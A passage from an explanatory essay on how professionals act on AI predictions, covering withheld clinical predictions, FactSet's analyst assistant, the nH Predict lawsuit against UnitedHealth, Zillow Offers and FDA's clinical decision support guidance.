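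The paper's full title says that selective prediction increases false negatives, which is true only compared with using no AI. Showing clinicians the misleading predictions led to just as many missed treatments as withholding them, and to more unnecessary treatments. A hospital that already uses such a tool would probably gain by withholding these predictions. A hospital without one should worry more about the missed treatments, because an untreated infection or failing heart can be more dangerous than an unnecessary drug.

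The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. Or the scores they saw may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. If the display shows a score of 85 for pneumonia and none for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily and seems to explain the patient's breathlessness. An earlier study of a wildlife conservation task, in which the AI showed either all of its output or none, found that withholding did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. The problem may therefore come from hiding some predictions while showing others.

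The order of the cases could also have contributed, because every clinician decided the cases without AI first. Simple fatigue doesn't fit the results well, because it should also have increased unneeded treatments, which stayed at about 40% when the predictions were withheld. But the trial can't rule out that clinicians became more reluctant to treat as it went on.

Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may help clinicians understand what a missing prediction means. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the two increases statistically, so training is worth trying but has not been shown to work. A more direct remedy would be to require clinicians to enter their own probability for each condition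 shown without a score before they can close the case, though this might not be enough, because the trial asked for a probability for every condition and still found more missed treatments.

### Choosing what to withhold without knowing the answer

The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which of the AI's predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of 135, deliberately including a few correct ones (about 11% of those withheld) to make the selection less perfect. This was a reasonable way to study how clinicians react, but no hospital can do the same, because it wouldn't know which predictions were wrong.

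A real tool has to choose which predictions to withhold using the information it has, usually its own stated probability. This limits how well it can pick out the wrong ones. Suppose a calibrated tool answers yes or no, whichever is more likely. When it gives its answer a 60% probability, it is wrong 40% of the time. The more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so however cautiously the hospital sets the rule, no more than about half of the predictions withheld for low confidence will be wrong. In the trial, 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong.

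Withholding a correct prediction has a cost, so the share of wrong ones matters. In the trial, withholding a misleading prediction raised accuracy by about 5 points compared with showing it. In Jabbour's earlier trial, ordinary predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points compared with no tool. If withholding a correct prediction loses those 2.9 points, withholding improves accuracy only when the share of wrong predictions among those withheld is above

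2.9 / (2.9 + 5) = 37%

For a calibrated tool, this means withholding only the predictions it is less than about 63% sure of. That figure is rough, because it combines two trials that measured different decisions, and the 5-point gain is uncertain. The true threshold is probably lower, for two reasons. Some predictions are wrong, so correct ones must help more than the average prediction does, and clinicians may do worse after a prediction is withheld than they would with no tool.

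An earlier experiment with knee scans used a rule that a hospital could apply. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across the 8,000 readings, it corrected 833 wrong diagnoses and turned 132 correct ones wrong.

The researchers then looked for the range of AI outputs in which the AI was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. This range ran from 0.10 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 and covered only 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated the effect of withholding the AI's diagnosis for those 16 scans.

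| Across 8,000 readings | AI shown on every scan | AI withheld on 16 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the AI turned wrong | 132 | 77 |
| Wrong answers the AI turned right | 833 | 806 |
| Total wrong answers | 290 | 265 |

Misleading events fell by 42%, but total errors fell by only an estimated 9%. Nobody repeated the readings with the diagnoses withheld, so the researchers used each clinician's answer from the round without AI. This assumes that clinicians do as well when a prediction is withheld as when they have no AI, but in Jabbour's trial their accuracy was 7 points lower when it was withheld. The shortfall might be smaller with the knee tool, which made only one prediction per scan, but that would need to be measured. The estimated reduction is 25 errors in 640 readings (16 scans by 40 clinicians), so it would disappear if knowing that the AI had withheld its diagnosis led clinicians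 to give a wrong answer in an extra 4% of those readings. The researchers also chose the range and estimated its benefit on the same 200 scans, which tends to overstate the benefit.

The knee experiment gives a reason to withhold low-confidence predictions rather than show them with a warning. The display showed a confidence figure beside each diagnosis, which was the AI's accuracy on earlier scans with similar outputs. Misleading events were especially common where the figure was 25%, even though the researchers had told the clinicians that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable. The clinicians did not state how likely they thought each diagnosis was, so they may have believed the AI despite the figure or ignored the figure.

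Predictions in a range where the AI is usually wrong may be more useful corrected than hidden. If the AI is right only a quarter of the time about whether a ligament is torn, the opposite answer is right three-quarters of the time. A hospital that finds such a range should first try to recalibrate the tool. Withholding makes more sense for predictions that are still close to 50% after recalibration, or for kinds of patient on which nobody has tested the tool.

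### More material for busy analysts

Even accurate information can be a problem for financial analysts if there is too much of it to check. Xue and colleagues favour this explanation for why analysts' reports became richer but their earnings forecasts less accurate after the data company FactSet launched its AI assistant. Reports that cited FactSet also covered 24% more topics, and analysts were somewhat more likely to publish them within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

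The September 2026 version of the study measures accuracy against other analysts who cover the same company. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.157 standard deviations of those analysts' forecast errors. If the standard deviation is 10 cents a share, the loss is about 1.6 cents, which is modest for any single forecast. The change in accuracy varied widely between analysts.

| How the study divided the forecasts | Change under heavier demands | Change under lighter demands |
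|---|---|---|
| Many or few companies followed | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Small or large team | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Several companies' forecasts revised that day, or one | −0.205 | −0.066 |

All three changes under heavier demands are statistically significant, and none of those under lighter demands is. Comparing significance in this way can exaggerate the difference between the two groups, so a direct test of the gap between them is better. Only the gap between analysts who follow many companies and those who follow fewer is significant at the usual 5% level, and that is with a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass. The evidence that the busiest analysts lost most is therefore fairly good for that comparison and weaker for the other two.

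Several other results fit the explanation. The newer FactSet reports contained more mixed signals about a company's earnings, and forecasts in reports with mixed signals tended to be less accurate. Rushed work seems a less likely cause, because accuracy fell no further in the reports that came out soonest. An industry-wide trend also seems less likely, because reports that cited Bloomberg or other rival platforms showed no similar change. The machine-learning model mentioned earlier lost no accuracy with the same information, though its training data could include companies' results from after the forecasts it was making.

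The study has no data on who used the assistant or what it displayed. An analyst who cited FactSet may have taken a table from it without opening the assistant, and one who cited Bloomberg may have used ChatGPT. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so some of the analysts who cited it after the launch were different people. The researchers compared reports by the same analysts and about the same companies, which only partly solves this problem. The assistant retrieved data and drew charts, and the study did not measure how analysts read probabilities or whether they took an uncertain forecast as settled.

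Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang report in *AI-powered Analysts* that analysts at brokerage firms with greater AI integration issue more accurate earnings forecasts, particularly if they have less experience with the company. They attribute part of the improvement to AI reducing the effects of decision fatigue, the decline in judgement after many decisions. This conflicts with the FactSet results, in which the losses were greatest among analysts who had several forecasts to revise on the same day.

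Xue and colleagues cite two further studies that found benefits. Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT to examine how access affected analysts' accuracy, and Sheng and colleagues (2026) linked generative AI to better investment returns. Xue and colleagues suggest that a general chatbot mostly saves time on routine work, whereas the FactSet assistant gave analysts more material to check. That could explain why the results differ, but no study cited here compares the two kinds of tool among the same analysts. Brokerage firms also choose how much to invest in AI, and those that invest most may differ in other ways that improve forecasts.

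If the explanation is right, an assistant should show a busy analyst less, for example by putting the most relevant figures first and pointing out where they conflict. Xue and colleagues recommend this, as well as limiting how many companies an analyst covers at once and more closely reviewing reports that contain conflicting evidence. A brokerage firm could test these ideas on its own staff by saving each analyst's forecast before they open the assistant, logging what it displays, and comparing both the original and revised forecasts with actual earnings. Asking for an 80% range with each forecast would also show whether analysts become overconfident.

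## Deciding who may depart from the prediction

A professional can understand a sound, timely prediction and still have no practical way to act on her doubts about it. Her employer may judge her by how closely her decisions match the tool's output, or give her so many cases that she only has time to accept it. She may also expect more trouble for a mistake she makes by departing from the tool than for one she makes by following it. The estimate then becomes a rule in practice, even if everyone involved knows it is uncertain.

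Whether this happened is at the centre of an American lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients will stay in rehabilitation.

### What nH Predict estimates

Older Americans can get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. If a patient has a stroke or breaks a hip, the plan may pay for weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. A company called naviHealth manages these stays for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in 2020.

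Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the tool in a series for the health news site STAT. Staff enter a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answer questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software compares the patient with similar patients in a database of 6 million and estimates the length of stay. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated 17 days. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists other outputs, including the risk that the patient will return to hospital and the help the patient will need at home.

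A family can use an estimate of 17 days to plan roughly when to have a ramp fitted or hire a carer. But if 17 days is the median stay for such patients, half of them will stay longer, so day 17 is a poor cutoff for payment.

The estimate is also based on how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some patients leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A model trained on their records will predict short stays for people like them. For years, nursing homes had also kept some patients longer than necessary for profit, and a model trained on those records would predict stays that were too long. NaviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy that could show which error was larger.

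### A target of 1%

Both sides agree that the estimate affects when naviHealth reviews a patient's case. According to UnitedHealth Group, care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, use it to help decide when to check whether the patient still qualifies for payment. Coordinators can approve more days but can't refuse them. If they are unsure, they refer the case to a medical director, a physician who decides without relying on nH Predict. The company has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors.

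On paper, this gives the coordinators discretion in the patient's favour, but Ross and Herman report that performance goals discouraged them from using it. Confidential company documents set a 2022 target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. The 2023 target was under 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for up to 101. One patient could stay much longer than predicted if others left early.

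A target like this can be hard to meet even if the predictions are accurate. Suppose each patient's predicted stay is 17 days, and actual stays average 17 days with a standard deviation of 8. The variation partly cancels out in a large group, but much less in a small one.

| Patients counted together | Predicted days | Extra days allowed | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of missing the target |
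|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 459 | 4.6 | 42 days | 46% |
| 300 | 5,100 | 51 | 139 days | 36% |
| 10,000 | 170,000 | 1,700 | 800 days | 2% |

The first row uses the caseload of one case manager Ross and Herman observed. With these invented stays, she would miss the target almost half the time by chance alone. The same target would be a reasonable check on a whole company. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and was not applied by supervisors to individual patients. But a staff presentation the reporters obtained showed how case managers had done against the target each month.

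A case manager who is over the target can't make her patients recover faster, so the obvious way to meet it is to end some stays sooner. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. If a patient who was expected to stay 17 days got worse and went back to hospital after 3, the case manager's figures would improve, and she would have 14 more days for the rest of the group.

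Former employees told the reporters that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Other staff said managers questioned whether people who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining. These accounts come from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous. They are good evidence that some staff felt bound by the estimate, but they do not show how common this was. UnitedHealth said it considers many factors when judging employees and does not reward them for using a tool to deny care.

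Lack of time added to the pressure. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40. In a 40-hour week, 27 patients leave 89 minutes for each and 40 leave 60, including meetings, phone calls and reading records. Someone who wants to extend a stay has to find evidence and argue for the extension. People may let an output stand because correcting it takes work, as in the annotation experiment described in the first section. The reviewing physicians may have been short of time too. When staff complained in 2021 that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician was not necessarily reading everything they wrote. A senior manager later said that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents.

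In a training document, NaviHealth told case managers that if a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave, they should explain that the projection was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is fair, because the average for similar patients is a sensible starting point, but some answers must be able to change the decision. An association of nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past the predicted stay of 13.2 days. The prescription was a specific reason to expect a longer stay, but the health plan did not cover the extra days.

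Several former employees found the tool helpful for understanding what patients were likely to need, and said the problem was how managers applied it. They evidently understood that the prediction was only an estimate. A clearer display, or a range of 10 to 30 days instead of the single figure of 17, would have done little to help a case manager whose supervisor still counted the days above 17.

### The patients and the lawsuit

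The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) covers eight patients from five states, and the plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose Medicare Advantage benefits UnitedHealth denied because of the tool nH Predict. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors and knew that 90% of its outputs were wrong.

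The first named patient is Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. Across the named cases, families paid around $220,000.

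In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed on 4 September 2026, UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show the fractures and that he had physical therapy in early July. It also admits that it did not cover the services he received after the denial, but it denies that it wrongly used an algorithm to end his coverage.

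The other patients are Glennette Kell, Darlene Buckner, Carol Clemens, Frank Chester Perry, Jackie Martin, Carolyn Williams and William Hull. Their alleged denials date from 2022 to March 2024. By September 2026, the estates of five of the eight patients were pursuing the claims. This shows how slowly the case has moved, but it is not evidence that the denials caused any of the deaths.

The table separates what the plaintiffs allege from what journalists have reported and what the company says.

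| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | Ross and Herman's reporting | UnitedHealth's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool decide coverage? | Yes, in place of doctors | It starts the review, sets its date and can influence the result | No, physicians make every denial without relying on it |
| Was there a 1% target? | Yes, and it limited employees' discretion | Yes, in internal documents for 2023 | It was one of several measures, based on company-wide data |
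| Did employees risk their jobs by departing from the tool? | Yes | Former employees said so | It did not judge employees on this measure alone |
| Is the tool wrong 90% of the time? | Yes | Not reported | Denied |

The court has made no findings on these questions. In its September answer, the company denied the whole paragraph of the complaint that contains the 1% target. That paragraph makes several claims, including that the company deliberately limited its employees' discretion, so it is unclear from the denial whether the company now disputes that the target existed.

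An older case led to a ruling, though it involved a different insurer and predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth. In June 2019, the tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or reach the toilet without help. Ross and Herman obtained records showing that, two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day prediction when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her for more than three weeks of care.

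The records show that one physician used the prediction to justify ending coverage. This is hard to reconcile with naviHealth's statement to the reporters that the tool is not used for coverage decisions. The records don't show how often this happened, or whether it happened to the patients in the lawsuit.

The prediction can affect coverage by prompting reviews, even if every physician ignores it. If each review has a 5% chance of ending in a wrongful denial, a patient who has four reviews faces a 19% risk (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery under a UnitedHealthcare plan in 2022, had two denials overturned on appeal within weeks. His wife told Ross and Herman that a third followed a few days later and that they lost that appeal. A court could therefore accept that physicians made every denial and still have to decide how much the tool had contributed.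 European judges faced a similar question about credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

### Why 90% is not the tool's error rate

The plaintiffs base the 90% figure on appeals. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, either by the company or by administrative judges. The plaintiffs make this claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but have not yet been able to prove. Even if the claim is correct, appealed denials are unlikely to be typical of all denials, because a family is more likely to appeal if the patient is plainly too ill to go home.

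In Medicare Advantage, about 12% of refused requests for advance approval were appealed in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. At the 12% rate, 1,000 denials would lead to 120 appeals. If 90% of those succeeded, 108 denials would have been wrong and 12 right, and nobody would have checked the other 880.

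- If all 880 were right, 108 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 11%.
- If all 880 were wrong, 988 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 99%.

The appeals alone can't narrow this range. With an appeal rate of 0.2%, the range would run from 0.2% to almost 100%.

An independent reviewer could get a much better answer by examining a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. If 40 of 200 were wrong, the error rate for all denials would probably be between 15% and 26%.

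That would still be the error rate of the denials, not of the tool. NH Predict estimates a number of days, and a denial can be wrong even when the estimate is as good as possible. Suppose the tool predicts an accurate median stay for 1,000 patients. By the predicted day, 500 have recovered and gone home, and the other 500 still need care. If the insurer stops paying that day, all 500 denials are wrong and 100% of appeals would succeed, even though the tool is unbiased. In reality, some patients stay longer than they need to, so some denials would be right. But a high reversal rate may still result more from using the estimate as a deadline than from errors in the estimate.

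The error can also go unnoticed. If case managers keep stays within 1% of the predicted total, the recorded stays will closely match the predictions, however long the patients needed to stay. Anyone who tested the tool on those records would conclude that it was accurate. A fair test needs either an independent judgement of when each patient was ready to leave or records from a period when nobody enforced the prediction.

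The reversals are still not reassuring. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites a federal investigation which found that Medicare Advantage plans reversed 97% of the appealed denials of nursing stays that naviHealth had handled. If nearly every patient who appeals is entitled to care, the insurer should find out how many of those who did not appeal were also entitled to it. But even this figure may have little to do with nH Predict. Denials of admission requests come before the stay begins, and UnitedHealth Group states that coordinators have not used the tool in such reviews since May 2023.

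### What the court has ordered

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. UnitedHealth states in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and the court still has to decide whether the company kept to that. It does not have to decide whether each patient was medically entitled to more care, so the plaintiffs could win without showing how accurate nH Predict is.

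UnitedHealth then argued that it should not have to hand over much of what the plaintiffs wanted to see. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, the court largely sided with the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth had to produce:

- its policies for nursing facility claims since January 2017, and all documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict
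- documents on how the tool works, who developed it and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- records of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth
- evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care
- documents from the company's internal AI Review Board about the tool, and the names of its members

The staff records are the most important evidence on who could depart from the prediction. They would support the former employees' accounts if coordinators who often extended stays got worse evaluations than colleagues with similar patients, and the company's if those coordinators did not.

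The court refused to give the plaintiffs the tool's source code, its data and the medical guidelines behind it. Without these, the plaintiffs' experts may find it hard to measure the tool's accuracy themselves, though the company's own analyses could contain accuracy tests. The court also refused to give them company-wide financial data and documents about types of facility where UnitedHealth does not use the tool.

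According to a 2024 Senate staff report mentioned in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using the company and its tool together, the rise doesn't show which of them caused it. naviHealth's managers might have denied more claims with any software or none. The order also doesn't settle whether nH Predict helps to decide coverage, leaving that argument for later in the case.

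In Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, said that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, "not AI". UnitedHealth initially had 21 days to produce the documents. It asked for another month because of the volume of records, and the court agreed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

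The case is far from a verdict. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them represent other patients, and required the case to be ready for trial by approximately 6 December 2027. These dates may change. In its *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts by a month, to 14 October, and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule. It also allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer. The amended answer invokes the filed rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The court had not certified a class when UnitedHealth filed that answer.

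### When departing feels riskier than agreeing

A professional can feel bound by a prediction even if her employer sets no target. Suppose an AI flags a possible tumour on a scan, and the radiologist who reads it puts the probability of a tumour at 5%. If the benefit of following up a real tumour is nine times the harm of an unnecessary follow-up, a follow-up is justified only when the probability is above 10%. She should therefore not order one, though she may feel she has to because the AI flagged the scan.

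But she may also be thinking about a lawsuit. If she dismisses the flag and the patient turns out to have a tumour, the hospital's records will show that the software found it and she overruled it. Suppose this makes a missed tumour feel five times as bad to her. The ratio rises from 9 to 45, and her threshold falls to

1 / (1 + 45) = 2.2%

She now orders the follow-up, although she still thinks there is a 95% chance that the patient does not need it.

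The pressure can also work in the other direction. If the AI finds nothing and she has a slight suspicion, she may not pursue it because she expects "the software found nothing" to be a good defence. In both cases, how she expects a court to treat her affects her decision, even if that expectation is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues found little sign of such fears in their chest X-ray experiment. But nobody could sue over those readings, so we can't infer from the results how the same radiologists behave at work.

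A hospital can reduce the imbalance by keeping the same records for agreement and disagreement. If the software requires a written reason only when a doctor overrides it, agreeing is quicker and safer for her. Requiring a short reason in a random sample of all cases would remove that difference. If the hospital also saved her own estimate before she saw the AI's, it would have evidence that she had examined the scan and not simply ignored a warning, although a lawyer could use the same record against her.

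### Buying houses at the predicted price

When a company buys houses at prices set by a model, homeowners are free to reject the model's price even if the company's staff are not. Zillow, an American property website, ran such a business, Zillow Offers, from 2018 to 2021. It bought houses directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. When Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close the business, it told shareholders that its plan had depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead, and that prices had proved much less predictable than expected.

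Published totals for Zillow's losses differ, partly because they count different things. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It predicted a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The home-buying division lost $881 million that year, including running costs such as staff and interest.

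A company like this can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose they are unbiased, with errors that follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. The company offers each owner exactly what the model predicts. The owners know what their houses are worth and sell only if the offer is higher. Half of the offers are too low, and those owners refuse. The company buys only the houses it has overvalued, and on average it overpays by

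$20,000 × √(2/π) ≈ $16,000

If the buyer tested the model on all the houses it made offers for, it would find no bias. The bias appears only among the houses it bought. Lowering every offer by a fixed amount reduces the loss on each house but does not remove it.

| Offer | Owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | 50% | $16,000 |
| $20,000 below the forecast | 16% | $10,500 |
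| $40,000 below the forecast | 2% | $7,500 |

The business can still work if owners will accept less money for a quick and certain sale. If every owner would accept $20,000 less than the house is worth, an offer $20,000 below the forecast would again attract half of them. The company would then pay about $4,000 less than the true value on average, before repairs and other costs.

Real owners don't know exactly what their houses are worth, so the true effect would be smaller than in this example. Zillow's results don't show how much of its loss came from this kind of selection. The company itself blamed changes in the market, which are a separate risk. If prices fall by 5% while the company holds its houses, it loses $20,000 on every $400,000 house, and buying more houses doesn't spread the risk because their prices all fall together.

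Letting the company's staff adjust offers could help with selection, because an employee who visits the house may notice damp or road noise that the owner already knows about. If her visit halved the typical error to $10,000, the average overpayment in the first row would fall to $8,000. But this works only if she can lower offers as well as raise them. If her manager judges her by how many houses she buys, she will mostly raise offers, and the overpayment will grow.

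### When discretion improves decisions

Professionals have the most to add when they have relevant information that the tool lacks. A case manager who knows that a patient needs 16 more days of intravenous medicine has a reason to depart from an estimate based on other patients. Surgeons who have a kidney biopsy know about scarring that the donor index leaves out. Discussing nH Predict, the biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told Ross and Herman that a patient's condition often changes during a stay in ways that nobody can know at admission.

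People who have useful information do not always use it well. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment were free to depart from the AI's predictions, yet on average having the AI did not make them more accurate. An employer should therefore test whether overrides help, rather than assume that they do or don't.

A lender can easily do half of that test. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing 100 applicants, each with a 15% predicted chance of default. A loan officer approves them anyway because she has confirmed, for example, that they have found better jobs. If 9 of them default instead of the expected 15, that suggests her overrides were sensible. It doesn't prove it, because 9 or fewer would default about 6% of the time even if the model's prediction were right for every applicant.

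Her refusals are harder to check. If she refuses 100 applicants whom the model would have approved, the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid, so her refusals will look harmless however many good customers she turned away. To learn whether she was right, the bank has to lend to a random sample of the people she would have refused and accept that a few of those loans will fail.

A fuller test would randomly assign applications to officers who can change the model's recommendation and officers who can't, and compare the profits on all the applications in each group. Comparing officers who often override the model with those who rarely do is less reliable, because they may handle different kinds of customer. The bank also can't set targets for agreeing with the model during the test. If officers lose a bonus for overriding the model, they may do so only in the few cases they feel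 sure about, and the results won't show what they could do with real discretion.

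## Meeting the rules for hospitals, insurers and banks

An employer can require its staff to follow a prediction, but laws and regulators limit how the employer may use it. Most of these rules apply to the company that sells the tool or the institution that uses it, and only indirectly to the doctor or loan officer who reads the output. Some are laws, some are regulators' interpretations of laws, and the newest American guidance for banks is explicitly unenforceable.

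### Four tests for medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. Its maker may then need FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt only if it passes all four of these tests:

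1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
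4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the first test, tools that read X-rays, mammograms or photographs of skin lesions remain regulated as devices, however they present their output. A tool that works from a patient's written records may be exempt. Software that advises patients is a device, because the third test covers only health professionals.

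The tests don't mention probabilities, so a lot depends on how FDA interprets them. Its guidance doesn't bind companies, but a company that reads the law differently may have to defend that reading against FDA.

### Whether a risk probability can be exempt

FDA used to deny the exemption to tools that gave a risk probability or risk score for a particular disease. The 2022 version of its *Clinical Decision Support Software* classed these as a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output", which failed the third test. A message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease also failed. For example, a tool that listed three treatments for a doctor to consider could be exempt, but not one that estimated a patient's risk of heart disease at 12%.

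FDA based this partly on automation bias, expecting professionals to be more likely to accept a single output than one item from a list. But in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's wrong answer more often when they saw five diagnoses than when they saw one. This was one experiment with one language model, so it doesn't show that lists are generally worse, but it is a reason to doubt that they are safer. In its 2022 guidance, FDA also treated a probability and a verdict alike, although a clinician who sees "24% risk of sepsis" instead of "sepsis" learns that the patient probably does not have it.

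Lawyers for the industry objected on different grounds. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that the only legal test is whether software supports or provides recommendations, and that FDA added conditions about risk scores, urgency and single options that Congress had not written. Arnold & Porter (2022) suggested that FDA might have become less lenient towards low-risk software because of concerns about the accuracy of tools in electronic health records. This is plausible, because the Michigan study of the Epic Sepsis Model had appeared the year before, but it is a guess about FDA's motives.

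On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced the guidance and deleted the sentence about risk probabilities. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA still did not accept that risk probabilities pass the third test. Instead, FDA offers enforcement discretion, which means that the software is still legally a device but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. FDA can change its mind later. The offer applies if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the tests. Some of FDA's paired examples appear below.

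| FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours, or one that adds genetic data of unproven relevance |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
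| A specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, from symptoms and medical history | The same recommendation from software that also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| A single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable | A definitive diagnosis from images or heart-monitor traces |

The examples leave a gap between 24 hours and 90 days. The readmission score that Brown and colleagues studied covers 30 days, so its developers could not tell from the table whether it counts as a device. The time horizon also does not settle every case. Among its examples of devices, FDA still lists software that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure, and it gives no horizon for that prediction.

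The phrase "only one option" is also unclear when applied to a probability. A 12% risk of heart disease is not an option, and a doctor and patient could reasonably respond to it with drugs, a change of diet or no action. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. Developers therefore get more guidance from the examples than from the principle.

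### Urgent decisions and automation bias

Law firms disagree about how much FDA changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes FDA as "walking back" its concerns about automation bias and time-critical decisions, which would let more software avoid device regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says FDA moved automation bias to the fourth test. Covington concludes that FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed.

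FDA's text supports Cooley and Covington. FDA removed its discussion of time-critical decisions and automation bias from the third test. But under the fourth, it says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also still warns about automation bias. An urgent tool is a device whichever test it fails, because software must pass all four to be exempt. On 29 January, FDA reissued the document to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The corrected version still describes several urgent tools as failing the third or fourth test.

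A sepsis alert remains a device under this guidance. FDA's list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm. Replacing the alarm with "Sepsis risk 22%" would probably not make the tool exempt, because the doctor's decision would be just as urgent.

FDA did drop its 2022 claim that a single output is more likely than a list to cause automation bias. Given the experiment with five diagnoses, that change is defensible.

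Cooley criticises FDA for supporting its concern with only one source, a 2004 paper from an aerospace engineering conference. The citation is weak, but later trials support the concern, finding that mammogram readers and hospital doctors often follow wrong advice. There is less evidence that urgency makes this worse. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had only ten seconds, but it led them to a wrong decision just as often without that limit.

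Keeping urgent tools under device regulation is still reasonable. Regulation does not ban them, and it lets FDA ask for evidence about software that users have little time to check.

### What developers have to tell the reader

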